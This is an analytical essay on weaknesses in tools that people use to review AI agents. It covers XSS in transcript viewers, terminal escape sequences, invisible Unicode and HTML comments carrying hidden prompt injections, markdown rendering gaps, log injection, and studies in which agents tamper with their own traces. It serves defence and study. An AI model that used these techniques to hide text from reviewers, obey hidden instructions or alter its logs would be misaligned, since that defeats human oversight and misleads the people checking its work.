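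OpenCode's developers disabled the link feature on 9 January 2026. They could do this without waiting for users to update, because the chat page loaded part of its code from their servers. Version 1.1.10 also disabled the web page and the control interface. The developers still urged users to upgrade, since any later XSS flaw in the page would expose the older versions again.

Severity scores for this flaw vary widely. MITRE's record lists 9.4. On the older scale, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) lists 9.6, while CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22813*, from Croatia's national response team, lists 6.1. The lower score assumes limited harm to data and none to the computer's availability, which might be fair for a script confined to a web page but makes no sense for one that can start programs. Anyone who ranks flaws in oversight tools by score should check whether the scorer accounted for what the reviewer's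 session can do.

### Why the developers left out the escaping

All four products put text from a conversation into a web page as HTML. The Discourse case is the clearest evidence that developers trusted the model. Discourse's developers passed the model's reply through the htmlSafe function, which marks text as safe and so exempts it from the escaping the page would otherwise apply.

The other products lacked this protection, and the reason is less certain. Readers expect headings, tables and bold type in an agent's reply, which they may not expect in a comment box, so the developer cannot simply escape everything. Markdown also permits HTML tags, and a renderer that supports the full notation will pass them on. A developer who thinks of the reply as the product's own writing could easily leave those tags unfiltered.

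Trust in the model does not fully explain these flaws. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw Dashboard v3.0.0 Stored XSS via Failed Login Username Field* describes a second stored XSS flaw in the dashboard, scored 9.3. An outsider could submit a script as the username in a failed login, and it would run when the administrator opened the notification panel. Developers have no reason to trust a username from a failed login, so this project seems to have neglected escaping in general. Cybernews likewise faults Lenovo for failing to check both what visitors typed and what Lena answered.

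Cybernews recommends filtering both the visitor's messages and the chatbot's replies. Filtering the replies is much more useful, because a visitor can request a script in plain English, with no special characters for an input filter to catch, and the tags appear only when the model writes them. Escaping text when the page displays it also covers text that reached the database by some other path. Where the page needs formatting, developers can use a sanitising library or a sandboxed frame (a sealed-off part of the page). A strict content security policy can block scripts that get through.

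### An account takeover that did not involve agent output

LangChain's LangSmith is a widely used tool for monitoring and debugging applications built on language models. It records each step an application takes, and handles nearly a billion events a day according to Miggo Security. Miggo found a flaw in LangSmith, CVE-2026-25750, that let an attacker take over a user's account. The consequences were much like those of the XSS cases, but the attack didn't require an agent to write anything.

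LangSmith Studio, which developers use to work on agents, let a link set the server it sent requests to and did not check the server's name. If a logged-in user visited a malicious page, the page could open Studio with the attacker's server filled in, and the browser would send the user's session token there. The token worked for about five minutes, which Underhill (2026), in *Hack the AI Brain*, considers long enough to retrieve data or change settings.

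An attacker with a stolen account could read the instructions that defined an application's behaviour and the raw data its tools had sent and received. Miggo's examples include database queries, customer records and private source code. The attacker could also change settings or delete projects.

Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed its cloud service on 15 or 20 December (Miggo gives both dates) and released a patch on 20 December for customers who run LangSmith themselves. LangSmith now sends requests only to servers that the user has approved. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

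OpenCode's links had a similar weakness, and one of its pages also ran scripts from replies. In LangSmith, the unchecked server address was serious even without a script flaw. Escaping all transcript text would not have protected LangSmith's users, and neither would a better-behaved agent. A company that has dealt with hostile agent output still has to secure its oversight tools like any other software that holds sensitive data.

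Reducing what a reviewer's session can reach would limit the damage from both kinds of attack. Miggo advises companies to remove sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring tool. Removing passwords and access keys hardly affects a reviewer's work, but removing the results of tool calls makes it harder, because a reviewer needs to see what a database returned to check whether an agent reported the query honestly.

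## Control sequences that change what a terminal shows

Coding agents often run in a terminal. The terminal executes escape sequences, which are commands embedded in the text it prints, though it doesn't process HTML or run scripts from a reply. An agent, or anyone steering it, can use these sequences to change what the reviewer sees.

### Why printed text can control a terminal

The first terminals had a screen and a keyboard and were connected to a computer by a cable. The computer sent them a single stream of characters, so a program had to put commands to clear the screen or move the cursor into that stream. A terminal today is usually a program running in a window, but it imitates the old hardware. Most copy the VT100 and later models from Digital Equipment Corporation, according to David Leadbeater, who audited terminal programs in 2022 and 2023 and published the results on dgl.cx.

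Programs still rely on this arrangement. For example, a progress bar that fills up on one line is a series of lines printed on top of each other. The terminal executes a control sequence in an agent's reply in the same way.

### What the commands can do

Colour changes are the mildest effect, but they can mislead if a tool uses colour to show who is speaking, and they can hide text by matching it to the background. Other commands move the cursor so that new text covers old text, or clear a line or the whole screen, so the reviewer sees only the final state of the screen. Leadbeater points out that a plain backspace character, which is not an escape sequence, can also disguise text in this way.

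Some terminals also support clickable links. In Rehberger's December 2024 tests on Embrace The Red, a model reply put data from the conversation into such a link in the terminal built into the code editor VS Code. The editor asked the user to confirm before it opened the address. Apple's Terminal did not support such links, but it could leak data without a click. One command tells a terminal which folder the user is working in and can include the name of a computer. Apple's Terminal looked that name up on the internet, which sent the name, and any data in it, to an outside server, much as an image address in a chat window can. Leadbeater described this leak in 2023, and Rehberger found that it still worked more than a year later.

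Control sequences can also replace the contents of the clipboard, so that a user pastes something other than what they copied. If the pasted text ends in a line break, a terminal may immediately run it as a command. Most terminals Rehberger tested removed the final line break, but some did not.

The worst effects come from bugs in terminals. Leadbeater's audit led to ten CVEs for flaws that could let printed text run code. Several involved terminals' replies to queries. For instance, a program can request the window's title, and the terminal returns it as if the user had typed it, so an outsider who controls the reply can choose what appears at the user's prompt. HD Moore published this problem in 2003, and nearly all terminals then turned title reporting off, but in 2022 Leadbeater found several that had it on by default.

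### Findings about agents, 2023 to 2026

Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, printed its system messages in different colours, including those a user needed to decide which commands to allow. In 2023 its developers disclosed that an outside resource, such as a web page the agent visited, could get the model to repeat escape sequences encoded as ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Auto-GPT decoded them and printed them as part of the model's "thinking process", so the user could see a misleading message that looked like one of Auto-GPT's own. Version 0.4.3 fixed the flaw.

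The model in that case did not have to produce any control characters. In a post that MITRE dates to 25 November 2024, Leon Derczynski reported that many models can produce them, and Rehberger then tested whether prompt injection could make them do so. He wrote a small command-line program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the reply. When he had it summarise a hostile page, the reply changed the text colour, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the terminal beep. Some demonstrations took a few attempts. Because Rehberger built the program for these tests and it printed replies unfiltered by default, his results show that the attack works but not how many real products were vulnerable to it.

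The first test described here of a major vendor's product dates from April 2025, when Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* examined version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool supplies a description of itself and returns output when the agent calls it. That version of Claude Code did not filter escape sequences from the tool descriptions or the output.

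Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, set up a tool that returned a dull description of the user's computers. They added a sentence, in a colour the user couldn't see, stating that the user had to download Python from a particular server. The model read it and directed the user to that server. They also describe covering an instruction with a fake report of a clean security scan, and clearing the screen to hide a longer instruction.

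The escape sequences kept the user from noticing the instruction. They did not help persuade the model, which would have read the same instruction in plain text. The test covered one early version of one product, so it does not show how Claude Code or any other command-line agent behaves now.

According to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), OpenClaw's command-line approval prompt displayed tool titles without fully sanitizing them, so a malicious title could change the text shown in the prompt and in the permission log. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. The advisory's text lists 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, but its package data lists 2026.3.28, so the later version is the safer one to rely on.

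NVD's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) lists a medium severity score of 5.3. That score covers only a small loss of integrity, not the effects of anything the user approves because of the false display.

The same mistake occurs in software unrelated to agents. The administrators' command-line tool for Mattermost, a team chat program, printed users' posts with the escape sequences intact. GCVE (2026) lists fake prompts and clipboard hijacking among the possible results.

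### Deleting control characters, showing them, or permitting a few

Deleting control characters before printing gives the reviewer the cleanest screen. Text that an attacker meant to cover also stays visible, because nothing overwrites it, but the reviewer doesn't learn that anyone tried to cover it. There is almost never an innocent reason for an agent's summary to contain a command that clears the screen, so silent deletion removes good evidence of an attack.

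Deleting control sequences from an approval prompt can introduce a new error if the program cleans only the text it displays. In the permission dialog from MITRE's catalogue, the program displayed a cleaned file name but went on using the original. OpenClaw's developers avoided this by cleaning the tool's title at its source.

Caret notation preserves evidence of control characters by printing each one as a caret followed by another character, which has no effect on the terminal. The Unix command cat, which prints files, has long done this with the option -v. Rehberger recommends visible encoding as the default for model output and has published functions for it in Python and Go. The drawback is that every change of colour in a table of test results becomes a few stray symbols, which matters little to someone investigating an incident but is a nuisance for someone watching an agent all day.

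Trail of Bits proposes a simpler version that replaces only the escape character with a placeholder, arguing that every sequence modern terminals recognise begins with it. But Leadbeater's audit found that a few terminals, including Kitty and WezTerm, accepted a second set of control characters by default. He considers replacing the escape character a good compromise against the security flaws in his audit, but warns that it doesn't stop text from being disguised. Since disguised text is the main danger for a reviewer, an oversight tool should treat all control characters alike.

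MITRE's new guidance for language models suggests a similar approach, allowing only printable characters and chosen whitespace, and rates its effectiveness as high. But its examples of whitespace include the carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so later text can overwrite earlier text. An oversight tool would be safer excluding carriage returns.

A short list of permitted commands, usually just colours, is a compromise between safety and readability, and is easier to get right than a list of forbidden ones. OpenClaw, for example, already removed some escape sequences before the flaw became known, but the fix had to cover a whole family that the earlier code had removed only in part. Permitting colours still leaves a gap, because the Trail of Bits test made a sentence invisible using colour alone. A safer tool would permit only colours that are readable against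 the user's background.

Some programs instead process the output in a separate, simulated terminal, then draw the result on the real one. Mosh, a program for remote logins, works this way, and Leadbeater considers its isolation complete. With this isolation, an agent's output could not reach the clipboard or trigger a lookup. But the simulated terminal would still execute the command that covers a line, so the reviewer would see only the text on top.

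Whichever method a developer chooses, filtering has to happen after the model's reply is decoded and before the harness adds its own colours and cursor movements. Filtering the raw reply would not have helped Auto-GPT, because the control characters didn't exist until Auto-GPT decoded it. Once the harness has added its own control sequences, no filter can separate them from the model's.

### Whether the model, the terminal or the printing program should do it

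MITRE also suggests keeping escape codes out of the vocabulary of tokens a model can produce. It rates this as having limited effectiveness, since a model might still assemble a code from several tokens. The published cases give more reasons to doubt it. In the Auto-GPT case, the model produced only ordinary characters. Rehberger found that a model with a tool for running code could have a program generate the control characters, which was more reliable than asking the model for them. In the Claude Code and OpenClaw cases, the characters came from outside tools, so changing the model's vocabulary would not have stopped them.

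That leaves the terminal and the program that prints to it. The developers of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, argued over these two for more than a year. When a user copies a project from a server, Git prints the server's messages after the label "remote:". OSV's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025) explains that Git passed these messages to the terminal unfiltered, so a malicious server could hide information or mislead the user into running an untrusted script. The entry rates the flaw's severity as high, with a score of 7.5. A Git server is in a similar position to an agent in a harness, because in both cases a trusted program prints someone else's words beside its own.

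Johannes Schindelin, who works on Git for Windows, reported the flaw in November 2024 and supplied patches that let colour codes through and show all other control characters in caret notation. Git for Windows adopted the patches. On Git's private security list, all but one reviewer opposed including them in the main security release, so in January 2025 he made his case on the public list (Schindelin (2025), in *Sanitize sideband channel messages*).

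The contributor brian m. carlson answered that terminals should fix this problem. The same characters can reach a terminal when a user logs in to an untrusted machine or prints a downloaded file, and changing Git would fix neither case. Any terminal that lets printed text type commands has a bug. Carlson also knew of many organisations whose servers run build tools when someone submits code. Those tools use cursor commands for progress bars and other commands for links, so filtering would garble their output, and users would find the cause hard to diagnose. Carlson thought the filter would have been a nice feature at the start, but that it was now too late to add it.

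Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, doubted that overwriting text was especially dangerous, because a malicious server could already print an instruction to run a harmful command, and some users would follow it even with the "remote:" label in front. Phillip Wood, another contributor, was more sympathetic. He wanted to stop a remote program from passing off its messages as Git's own without breaking legitimate output. He also believed that terminals from the past twenty years were safe from attacks that type commands into them.

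Schindelin replied that terminals offer powerful commands, and programs that use them must send only the ones they intend. He pointed to tar and curl, two widely used command-line programs that clean untrusted text before printing it. He told Hamano that users rely on the label to know that a message came from outside, and a server that can move the cursor can erase the label. In *sideband*, Schindelin (2026) added that terminals "cannot" distinguish commands Git meant to send from those a server slipped in. The set of dangerous commands also changes as terminals gain features.

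Schindelin's argument is stronger when the danger is a misleading display. A terminal that refused to move the cursor would be useless, and it can't tell which movements to refuse. Carlson is right that when printed text runs code, the terminal has a bug, wherever the text came from. But Leadbeater's audit weakens the assumption that terminal developers have dealt with such bugs, since some of the flaws he found were simple variants of ones published in 2003 and 2008.

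Carlson also tested the patches by copying a project over SSH, the protocol for secure remote logins, from a server altered to send an escape sequence. The terminal still changed colour because the text reached it through SSH, not through the channel that Git filtered. Carlson concluded that the patches would give a false sense of security. Schindelin replied that they covered connections over HTTPS and that partial protections add up. An agent's harness could have the same gap if it filters the model's replies but lets the commands it runs print directly to the terminal.

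By January 2026 the remaining disagreement was over whether the protection should be on by default. Red Hat was already shipping the patches in its versions of Linux, turned off by default. Hamano (2026), in *sideband*, welcomed that arrangement and called it irresponsible to break users' working setups. Schindelin objected that people who had never heard of the flaw would not turn the protection on. He offered to leave it off until Git 3.0, the next release in which changes that break existing setups would be allowed.

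Hamano (2026) announced in *Git v2.55.0* on 29 June that Git now disables most control sequences from remote servers by default, but still allows colours. According to Git's documentation, users can permit cursor movement or erasing separately, allow everything or nothing, and choose different settings for different servers. This partly addresses Hamano's earlier complaint that such switches tend to force users to trust a server completely or not at all.

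Developers of agent tools have an easier decision than Git's developers did, at least for the model's own prose, because few users need an agent's summary to move the cursor. The decision is harder for the output of commands the agent runs, because that output includes the same kind of progress bars that carlson wanted to protect. A harness could draw the progress bars in a simulated terminal for the live view and keep the exact characters in the raw record, where a reviewer can read them in caret notation.

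## Text that is in the record but hidden on the screen

A terminal command can overwrite a line on the screen, but the line stays in the raw record. Web pages and markdown viewers also hide parts of the raw record, usually while working as their developers intended. Much of what they hide is harmless, such as the asterisks that mark bold text in markdown. It becomes a problem when seeing the hidden part would have changed the reviewer's decision.

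### How text disappears

Browsers don't display HTML comments, which are notes for whoever edits a page. Markdown permits HTML, so a comment in a markdown file is hidden when a viewer renders the file but visible in a text editor.

Styling can hide text too. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a shared document that contained a 300-word instruction to ChatGPT in white, size-one type. A person probably wouldn't have noticed it, but the model could still read it.

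Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has a group of invisible characters called tags, which include counterparts of ordinary letters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales depend on tags. A sentence written in tags doesn't appear on the screen, but many models can read it. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that models can also write in tags, so an agent could put invisible text in its own output.

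Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that had no visible effect. Some of the 130 may show up in other browsers or editors, according to the paper.

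Unicode also has invisible characters that set the direction of a stretch of text, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. In English text or program code, these characters can make the parts of a line appear in a different order from the one in the file, so the reader sees every letter but reads a different statement.

### When a person and a model read different versions

Hidden text is a problem mainly because a model usually receives the raw text, including words that a person cannot see on the screen. A person may approve a document based on its rendered view, while the agent follows instructions that the person never saw.

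Hidden text can also affect a summary that a second model writes for a person. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes an email with hidden text. When the recipient asked Google's assistant Gemini to summarise the email, the summary included a false warning that someone had compromised the recipient's Gmail password, with a phone number to call. A reviewer who relies on a model to summarise transcripts could likewise receive a false summary, and would find nothing in the displayed transcript to explain it.

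In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested hidden comments in skills, which are documents that tell an agent what tools it has and how to use them. They wrote a harmless skill for formatting code, then added an HTML comment to a second version. The comment told the model to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include access keys), read files containing login details and send data to an outside server. The two versions looked identical when rendered.

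The researchers gave each version to two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, and asked them to format some code. They counted an attack as successful if the reply named any of three tools the comment had asked for, whether or not anything ran. Both models named them when given the skill with the hidden comment but not when given the harmless one. With a defence in place, both models stopped proposing the tools and said they would ignore suspicious hidden instructions.

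Wang and colleagues say that a short defensive prompt "reliably" prevented the attack. The prompt told the models to treat skills as untrusted, not to read or send out sensitive data without the user's permission, and to report any hidden instructions. The defended setting also blocked access to sensitive files and environment variables, so the experiment did not test the prompt alone. The prompt probably explains why the models reported the comment, since blocking access to files would not make them do that. But the paper gives only a yes or no for each model and condition, with no success rates, which is too little to show that the prompt prevented the attack reliably.

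Invisible characters seem to be a less dependable way to steer a model. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Across 8,308 replies, compliance depended heavily on whether the model could run code and whether the prompt explained that hidden text was present:

| Condition | Share of replies that followed the hidden instruction |
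|---|---|
| No code tool, no hint | at most 1.1% for any model |
| Code tool, no hint | 0–11% |
| Code tool and decoding hints | up to 98–100% for the most susceptible models |

The last row measures how well models decode hidden text when the prompt explains how. Graves acknowledges that an outsider who controls only a web page or an email cannot normally add such hints to the prompt. The middle row is closer to the situation of a coding agent that opens a stranger's file, and 11% is still a poor rate for anyone relying on the agent to ignore the file.

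### Hidden instructions in GitLab Duo

GitLab is a code-hosting service like GitHub. Its assistant, Duo, answers questions about a page by reading the descriptions, comments and code on it. In Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, researchers planted instructions in all of these places, and Duo followed them. The researchers hid the instructions from people using invisible Unicode characters and white text written in GitLab's math notation.

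Duo could then recommend a malicious software package or tell a reviewer that a malicious merge request was safe. Duo had the same access as the person using it, so the researchers could also use an image address in its reply to send out code from a private project. GitLab sanitised the reply with a respected library, but that library permits image tags by default.

Legit Security reported the flaws on 12 February 2025 and published them on 22 May. GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying image and form tags that point to sites outside GitLab. This closes the route used to leak data, but it would not stop hidden text from influencing Duo's opinion of a merge request. Legit Security says GitLab also fixed the prompt injection, but does not describe how.

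Similar reports followed. On 1 June, rogerace (2025), in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*, told GitLab that anyone could change how Duo reviewed a merge request by commenting on it before the review was requested. In November, OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) recorded a flaw, already fixed and rated low severity (3.5), in which hidden prompts in merge request comments could leak confidential issues.

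### Source code that runs differently from how it reads

Text reordering became a well-known security problem through code written by people. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) described code that a human reviewer reads differently from a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. By placing direction characters inside quoted text or comments, which the compiler ignores, an attacker can make part of a comment look like working code, or working code look like a comment.

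Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve programming languages. In one, the screen shows a check that lets only administrators continue, but the check is inside a comment, so the program never runs it. Some code editors coloured the altered lines oddly, but Boucher and Anderson expected most developers not to notice.

With GitHub's help, they searched more than a billion changes submitted in 2021 for suspicious direction characters and found 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, such as badly formed text in languages written from right to left. The rest used similar techniques, including some to make code harder to read, which is not necessarily malicious. Even with so many false alarms, the search would have raised fewer than eight warnings per million changes, few enough for a reviewer to check.

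Boucher and Anderson contacted nineteen suppliers, and nine committed to a patch. The code hosts responded by making the characters visible. GitHub and Bitbucket show the direction characters as codes, GitHub also displays a banner, and GitLab marks both direction characters and lookalike letters. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) advises anyone who sees the banner to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning for hidden Unicode text in general, saying that such text may be interpreted by software differently from how it appears, "especially by AI".

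That warning did not cover a letter replaced with a look-alike, which is visible on the screen. In *Detecting malicious Unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), the maintainer of the command-line program curl complained that GitHub did not flag such a swap in a proposed change, while Gitea, a rival host, highlighted it. GitHub replied the same day that it was working on a fix. In the meantime, curl's developers added an automatic scan of every file in the project.

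For agents, the concern is any text that a person reads before a program acts on it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Trojan Source to coding agents, where a person may approve a command that differs from the one shown on the screen.

### Markdown that breaks without an attacker

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, found that models often create a gap between the record and the screen by mistake. In markdown, a line of three backticks starts a code block and another ends it, and the viewer displays the contents exactly as written. If an agent puts a document that has its own code blocks inside a code block, the viewer treats the first inner ending as the end of the outer block. The agent can prevent this by using more backticks for the outer block than for the inner ones.

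The study sorts the resulting errors into three classes. In premature closure, the outer block ends too early and a later marker opens a block that nothing closes. In an unclosed block, no suitable end marker appears, so the rest of the reply stays inside the block. In a latent collision, every marker has a match, but it can be the wrong one because the outer marker is not longer than the inner ones.

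Lee and Kang ran 19,128 responses from nine models through four markdown renderers. They counted a response as visibly corrupted if text from a block appeared outside it, ordinary text appeared inside a block, or a block was missing or extra.

| Class | Responses | Visibly corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,449 | 12.1% |
| Premature closure | 1,735 | 93.7% |
| Unclosed block | 2,281 | about 67% |
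| Latent collision | 6,663 | about 94% |

The renderers differed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so switching among them would not help. The 12.1% corruption rate for correct responses combines plain documents, none of which were corrupted, with documents that quote markdown's code-block notation, 41.0% of which were corrupted. "Correct" means only that the markers passed the study's checks.

Visible corruption usually makes words appear in the wrong role rather than removing them. If an agent quotes a file and the quoted block ends early, the rest of the file appears as headings and paragraphs in the agent's own message, and a reviewer may think the agent wrote them.

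The damage can also be hard to spot. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 answered a real user's request for a four-slide presentation in markdown. The page still looked like a plausible presentation, but a program extracting the file from the reply recovered only about half of it. The person could see more than the program did, the reverse of what happens with a hidden comment.

These errors are much less common in ordinary use than the table suggests, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke them. On 248 requests from public chat logs, sixteen models made such an error in 1.97% of responses. Newer models put their replies in an outer block less often, but when the prompt required one, six of the seven tested still failed at least 96% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed 34.7% of the time.

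### When a display choice counts as hiding

A tool that showed every character of every transcript would be unreadable, so every display leaves something out. An omission can reasonably count as tidying rather than hiding if the screen shows that text is missing, roughly how much, and how to see it. This test depends on what the reviewer can find out, not on anyone's intentions.

A collapsed section passes this test if the tool labels it, for example as 340 lines of test output, and the reader can open it with a click. A section is more doubtful if the agent's own markup creates it and supplies the heading, because a heading like "routine output" could cover anything. The tool can fix this by adding its own line count or by leaving such sections open.

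It is fine for a list of sessions to shorten messages if it marks where each was cut and the full text is one click away. Without the mark, the reviewer may think the fragment is the whole message. An editor that doesn't wrap long lines can also hide text. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) mentions malicious code indented so far that some editors don't show it, and recommends reformatting code automatically before review.

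Very long output is the hardest case to classify. If the reviewer can scroll through all 20,000 lines, the display hides nothing, even if line 14,000 is the one that matters. Calling this hiding would make the term useless, since any long transcript would qualify. But Wang and colleagues note that people often review documents quickly and only in part, and they recommend that tools highlight unusual instructions and mentions of sensitive tools. Search and highlighting address the problem of length, while a hidden comment requires a different renderer. An approval dialog padded until the command falls out of view is closer to hiding, because it prompts for a decision before the reviewer has seen the command.

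Some invisible characters also pass the test, because they change what appears on the screen. Examples are the character that joins two emoji and the ones that shape letters in Indian scripts. A run of Unicode tag characters that spells out a sentence in the middle of a paragraph fails, because nothing appears on the screen.

### Vendors' arguments over invisible characters

The security company FireTail found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed invisible instructions, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted them. In one test, described by vict0ni in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the title of a calendar invitation looked normal to the user but contained other text for Gemini to read. Google has argued against treating invisible text as a security flaw. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, it said that the attack "can only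 result in social engineering", meaning that it tricks a person rather than breaking into a system, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such tricks.

GitLab at first took a similar view of Duo. Techzine reported that the company did not consider the prompt injection a security issue because it did not lead directly to unauthorised access or code execution. Legit Security now says that GitLab did acknowledge it as a security issue.

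Others accept that there is a problem but leave the fix to someone else. The Java team told Boucher and Anderson that Trojan Source was a matter for code editors, not for the language. As far as Rehberger knows, Anthropic does not intend to stop its models from reading tags as instructions. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* concludes that developers who build on Claude must therefore deal with tags themselves, and names OpenAI as the only vendor that had dealt with them in the model or the service around it. An app can filter text that the model underneath would read, which may explain why FireTail found the Claude chatbot resistant when a coding tool built on Claude was not.

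AWS takes the opposite position to Google and calls filtering "fundamental" for critical applications. It acknowledges one drawback: models may see a few regional flags as plain black ones. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph, which makes the coding agent Amp, also treated invisible instructions as a flaw and fixed it. The argument for fixing the model or its service is that one repair protects every product that uses it. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* notes that Google's coding agent, Jules, inherited the weakness from Gemini more than a year after the first report.

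Google's argument is weak when applied to supervision, because people can be wary of a suspicious message only if they can see it, and an oversight tool that misleads the reviewer has failed even if nobody breaks into anything. The objection that filtering can damage legitimate text is stronger. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would break Indian scripts and emoji, and recommends targeting the patterns that carry hidden messages. A narrow filter can, however, miss other kinds of invisible characters. In Graves's tests, GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters, but with a code tool and hints it followed those hidden in another kind of invisible character about 70% of the time.

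An oversight tool can avoid much of this dilemma by showing visible placeholders, as it can for control characters in a terminal. It would show one wherever an invisible character has no visible effect on its neighbours, and leave emoji and Indian scripts alone. In text sent to a model, however, a placeholder might still carry the hidden message. Wang and colleagues recommend either removing hidden content before the model receives it or letting a person review exactly what the model will read.

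## Forged and altered log entries

A log is often the only account of what happened while nobody was watching, so a reviewer has nothing to check it against. A reviewer who suspects that a chat window doesn't show everything, by contrast, can check the raw record.

A program adds an entry to its log for each event, and many entries include text from outside the program. In an agent's log, this text might be a file name, a command or a message the agent wrote. OWASP's *Log Injection* describes log injection as using such text to forge entries or insert harmful content. The text can add a line that looks like a real entry, change how existing lines appear, or trigger an action in the logging software.

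### How one name becomes two entries

The textbook example is a failed login. A program writes "Login failed for" and then whatever name the visitor typed. OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, describes a visitor whose "name" consists of the word "guest", a line break and the text of a complete second entry. Simplified a little, the plain text log then contains two lines:

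```
Login failed for guest
Login failed for administrator
```

The second line looks exactly like a real entry, but nobody tried to log in as the administrator. The same trick can make a failed login look successful.

Structured logging stores each entry as a set of named fields instead of a sentence. JSON, a common format for this, does not allow a real line break inside a text field, so the software writes a backslash and the letter n in its place:

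```
{"event": "login failed", "name": "guest\nLogin failed for administrator"}
```

This log has one entry with a very odd name, which is also good evidence that somebody attempted a forgery.

The protection lasts only while every program that handles the entry keeps the fields separate. A viewer that turns JSON back into plain lines for easier reading may print the line break and recreate the false entry. CodeQL's *Log Injection*, part of the documentation for a code-checking tool, notes that if a log viewer displays entries as HTML, a forger can use HTML instead of line breaks.

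CodeQL recommends removing line breaks from plain text logs. OpenSSF's sample code escapes them, which is better for an investigator because they stay visible but harmless. The sample code also rejects any username that contains unexpected characters. That is sensible for usernames, but an agent's commands and file edits normally run over several lines, so a harness has to escape the line breaks rather than reject the entry.

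Log injection vulnerabilities are common in ordinary software. GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* lists 241 of them under CWE-117, the weakness class for this flaw.

### Monitoring tools that let events alter the display

Inspektor Gadget is a set of tools for monitoring what programs do on Linux computers. When an administrator runs it interactively, it prints events in columns by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-25996 Detail* explains that Inspektor Gadget printed text from those events without removing control characters or escape sequences. A monitored program could therefore add or delete lines on the administrator's screen. Other effects depended on the terminal and on how much text would fit in the event.

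An agent's supervisor is in much the same position as this administrator. Version 0.49.1 fixed the flaw. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences*, the tool's JSON output was already safe, so an administrator who had saved the events as JSON would still have had an accurate copy, unlike one who had only watched the columns.

The other recent case is in tracing-subscriber, a logging library that many Rust programs use. If a program logged a user's input, escape sequences in that input could reach the log reader's terminal and clear the screen or mislead the reader. OSV's *GHSA-xwfj-jgwm-7wp5* (2025) calls the impact "minimal" in isolation, but adds that such sequences could exploit bugs in a terminal. Version 0.3.20 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-58160, by escaping these sequences when it writes to a destination that may be a terminal. A CISA assessment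 dated 2 September 2025, reproduced by GCVE, recorded no exploitation.

GitHub scored the Inspektor Gadget flaw 6.9 out of 10 and the tracing-subscriber flaw 2.3. It rated the loss of integrity as low in both cases, but scored tracing-subscriber lower because it judged that attack to need special conditions and a person's involvement, although the Inspektor Gadget attack also needs someone to be looking at the screen. As with OpenClaw's approval prompt, the scores don't account for what a reader might do because of a false display.

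### Log4Shell and logging software that acts

Log4j is a Java logging library that many websites, business applications and industrial systems use. One feature replaced certain expressions in a log message with values it looked up, and the lookup could contact a server an attacker chose. Anyone without an account who could get such an expression into a log could run code on the computer that wrote it and take full control of that computer.

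CISA and its partner agencies date the disclosure of this flaw, known as Log4Shell, to 10 December 2021. It affected versions 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1. Within days, CISA (2021) was responding to "active, widespread exploitation". No published attack on agent oversight tools has led to exploitation of that kind so far. Apache, which maintains Log4j, restricted the lookups and then removed them from log messages in version 2.16.0.

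The damage occurred when Log4j wrote the entry, whether or not anyone opened the log, so a safer viewer would not have helped. The logging library itself has to treat every message as data, and a feature that makes messages more convenient can stop it from doing so.

Software that reads logs can also act on their contents. For example, a web log viewer can run a script embedded in an entry. *LogJack* (2026) examines another case, prompt injection of AI agents that diagnose faults from cloud logs.

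### Changing an entry after it is written

Someone with access to a stored log can edit the file directly instead of using log injection. Most agents keep a plain JSON log that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), whereas operating systems restrict who can change their logs. In *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (2026), Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that nine of ten combinations of model and harness could tamper with their own local records when they had full access to the computer.

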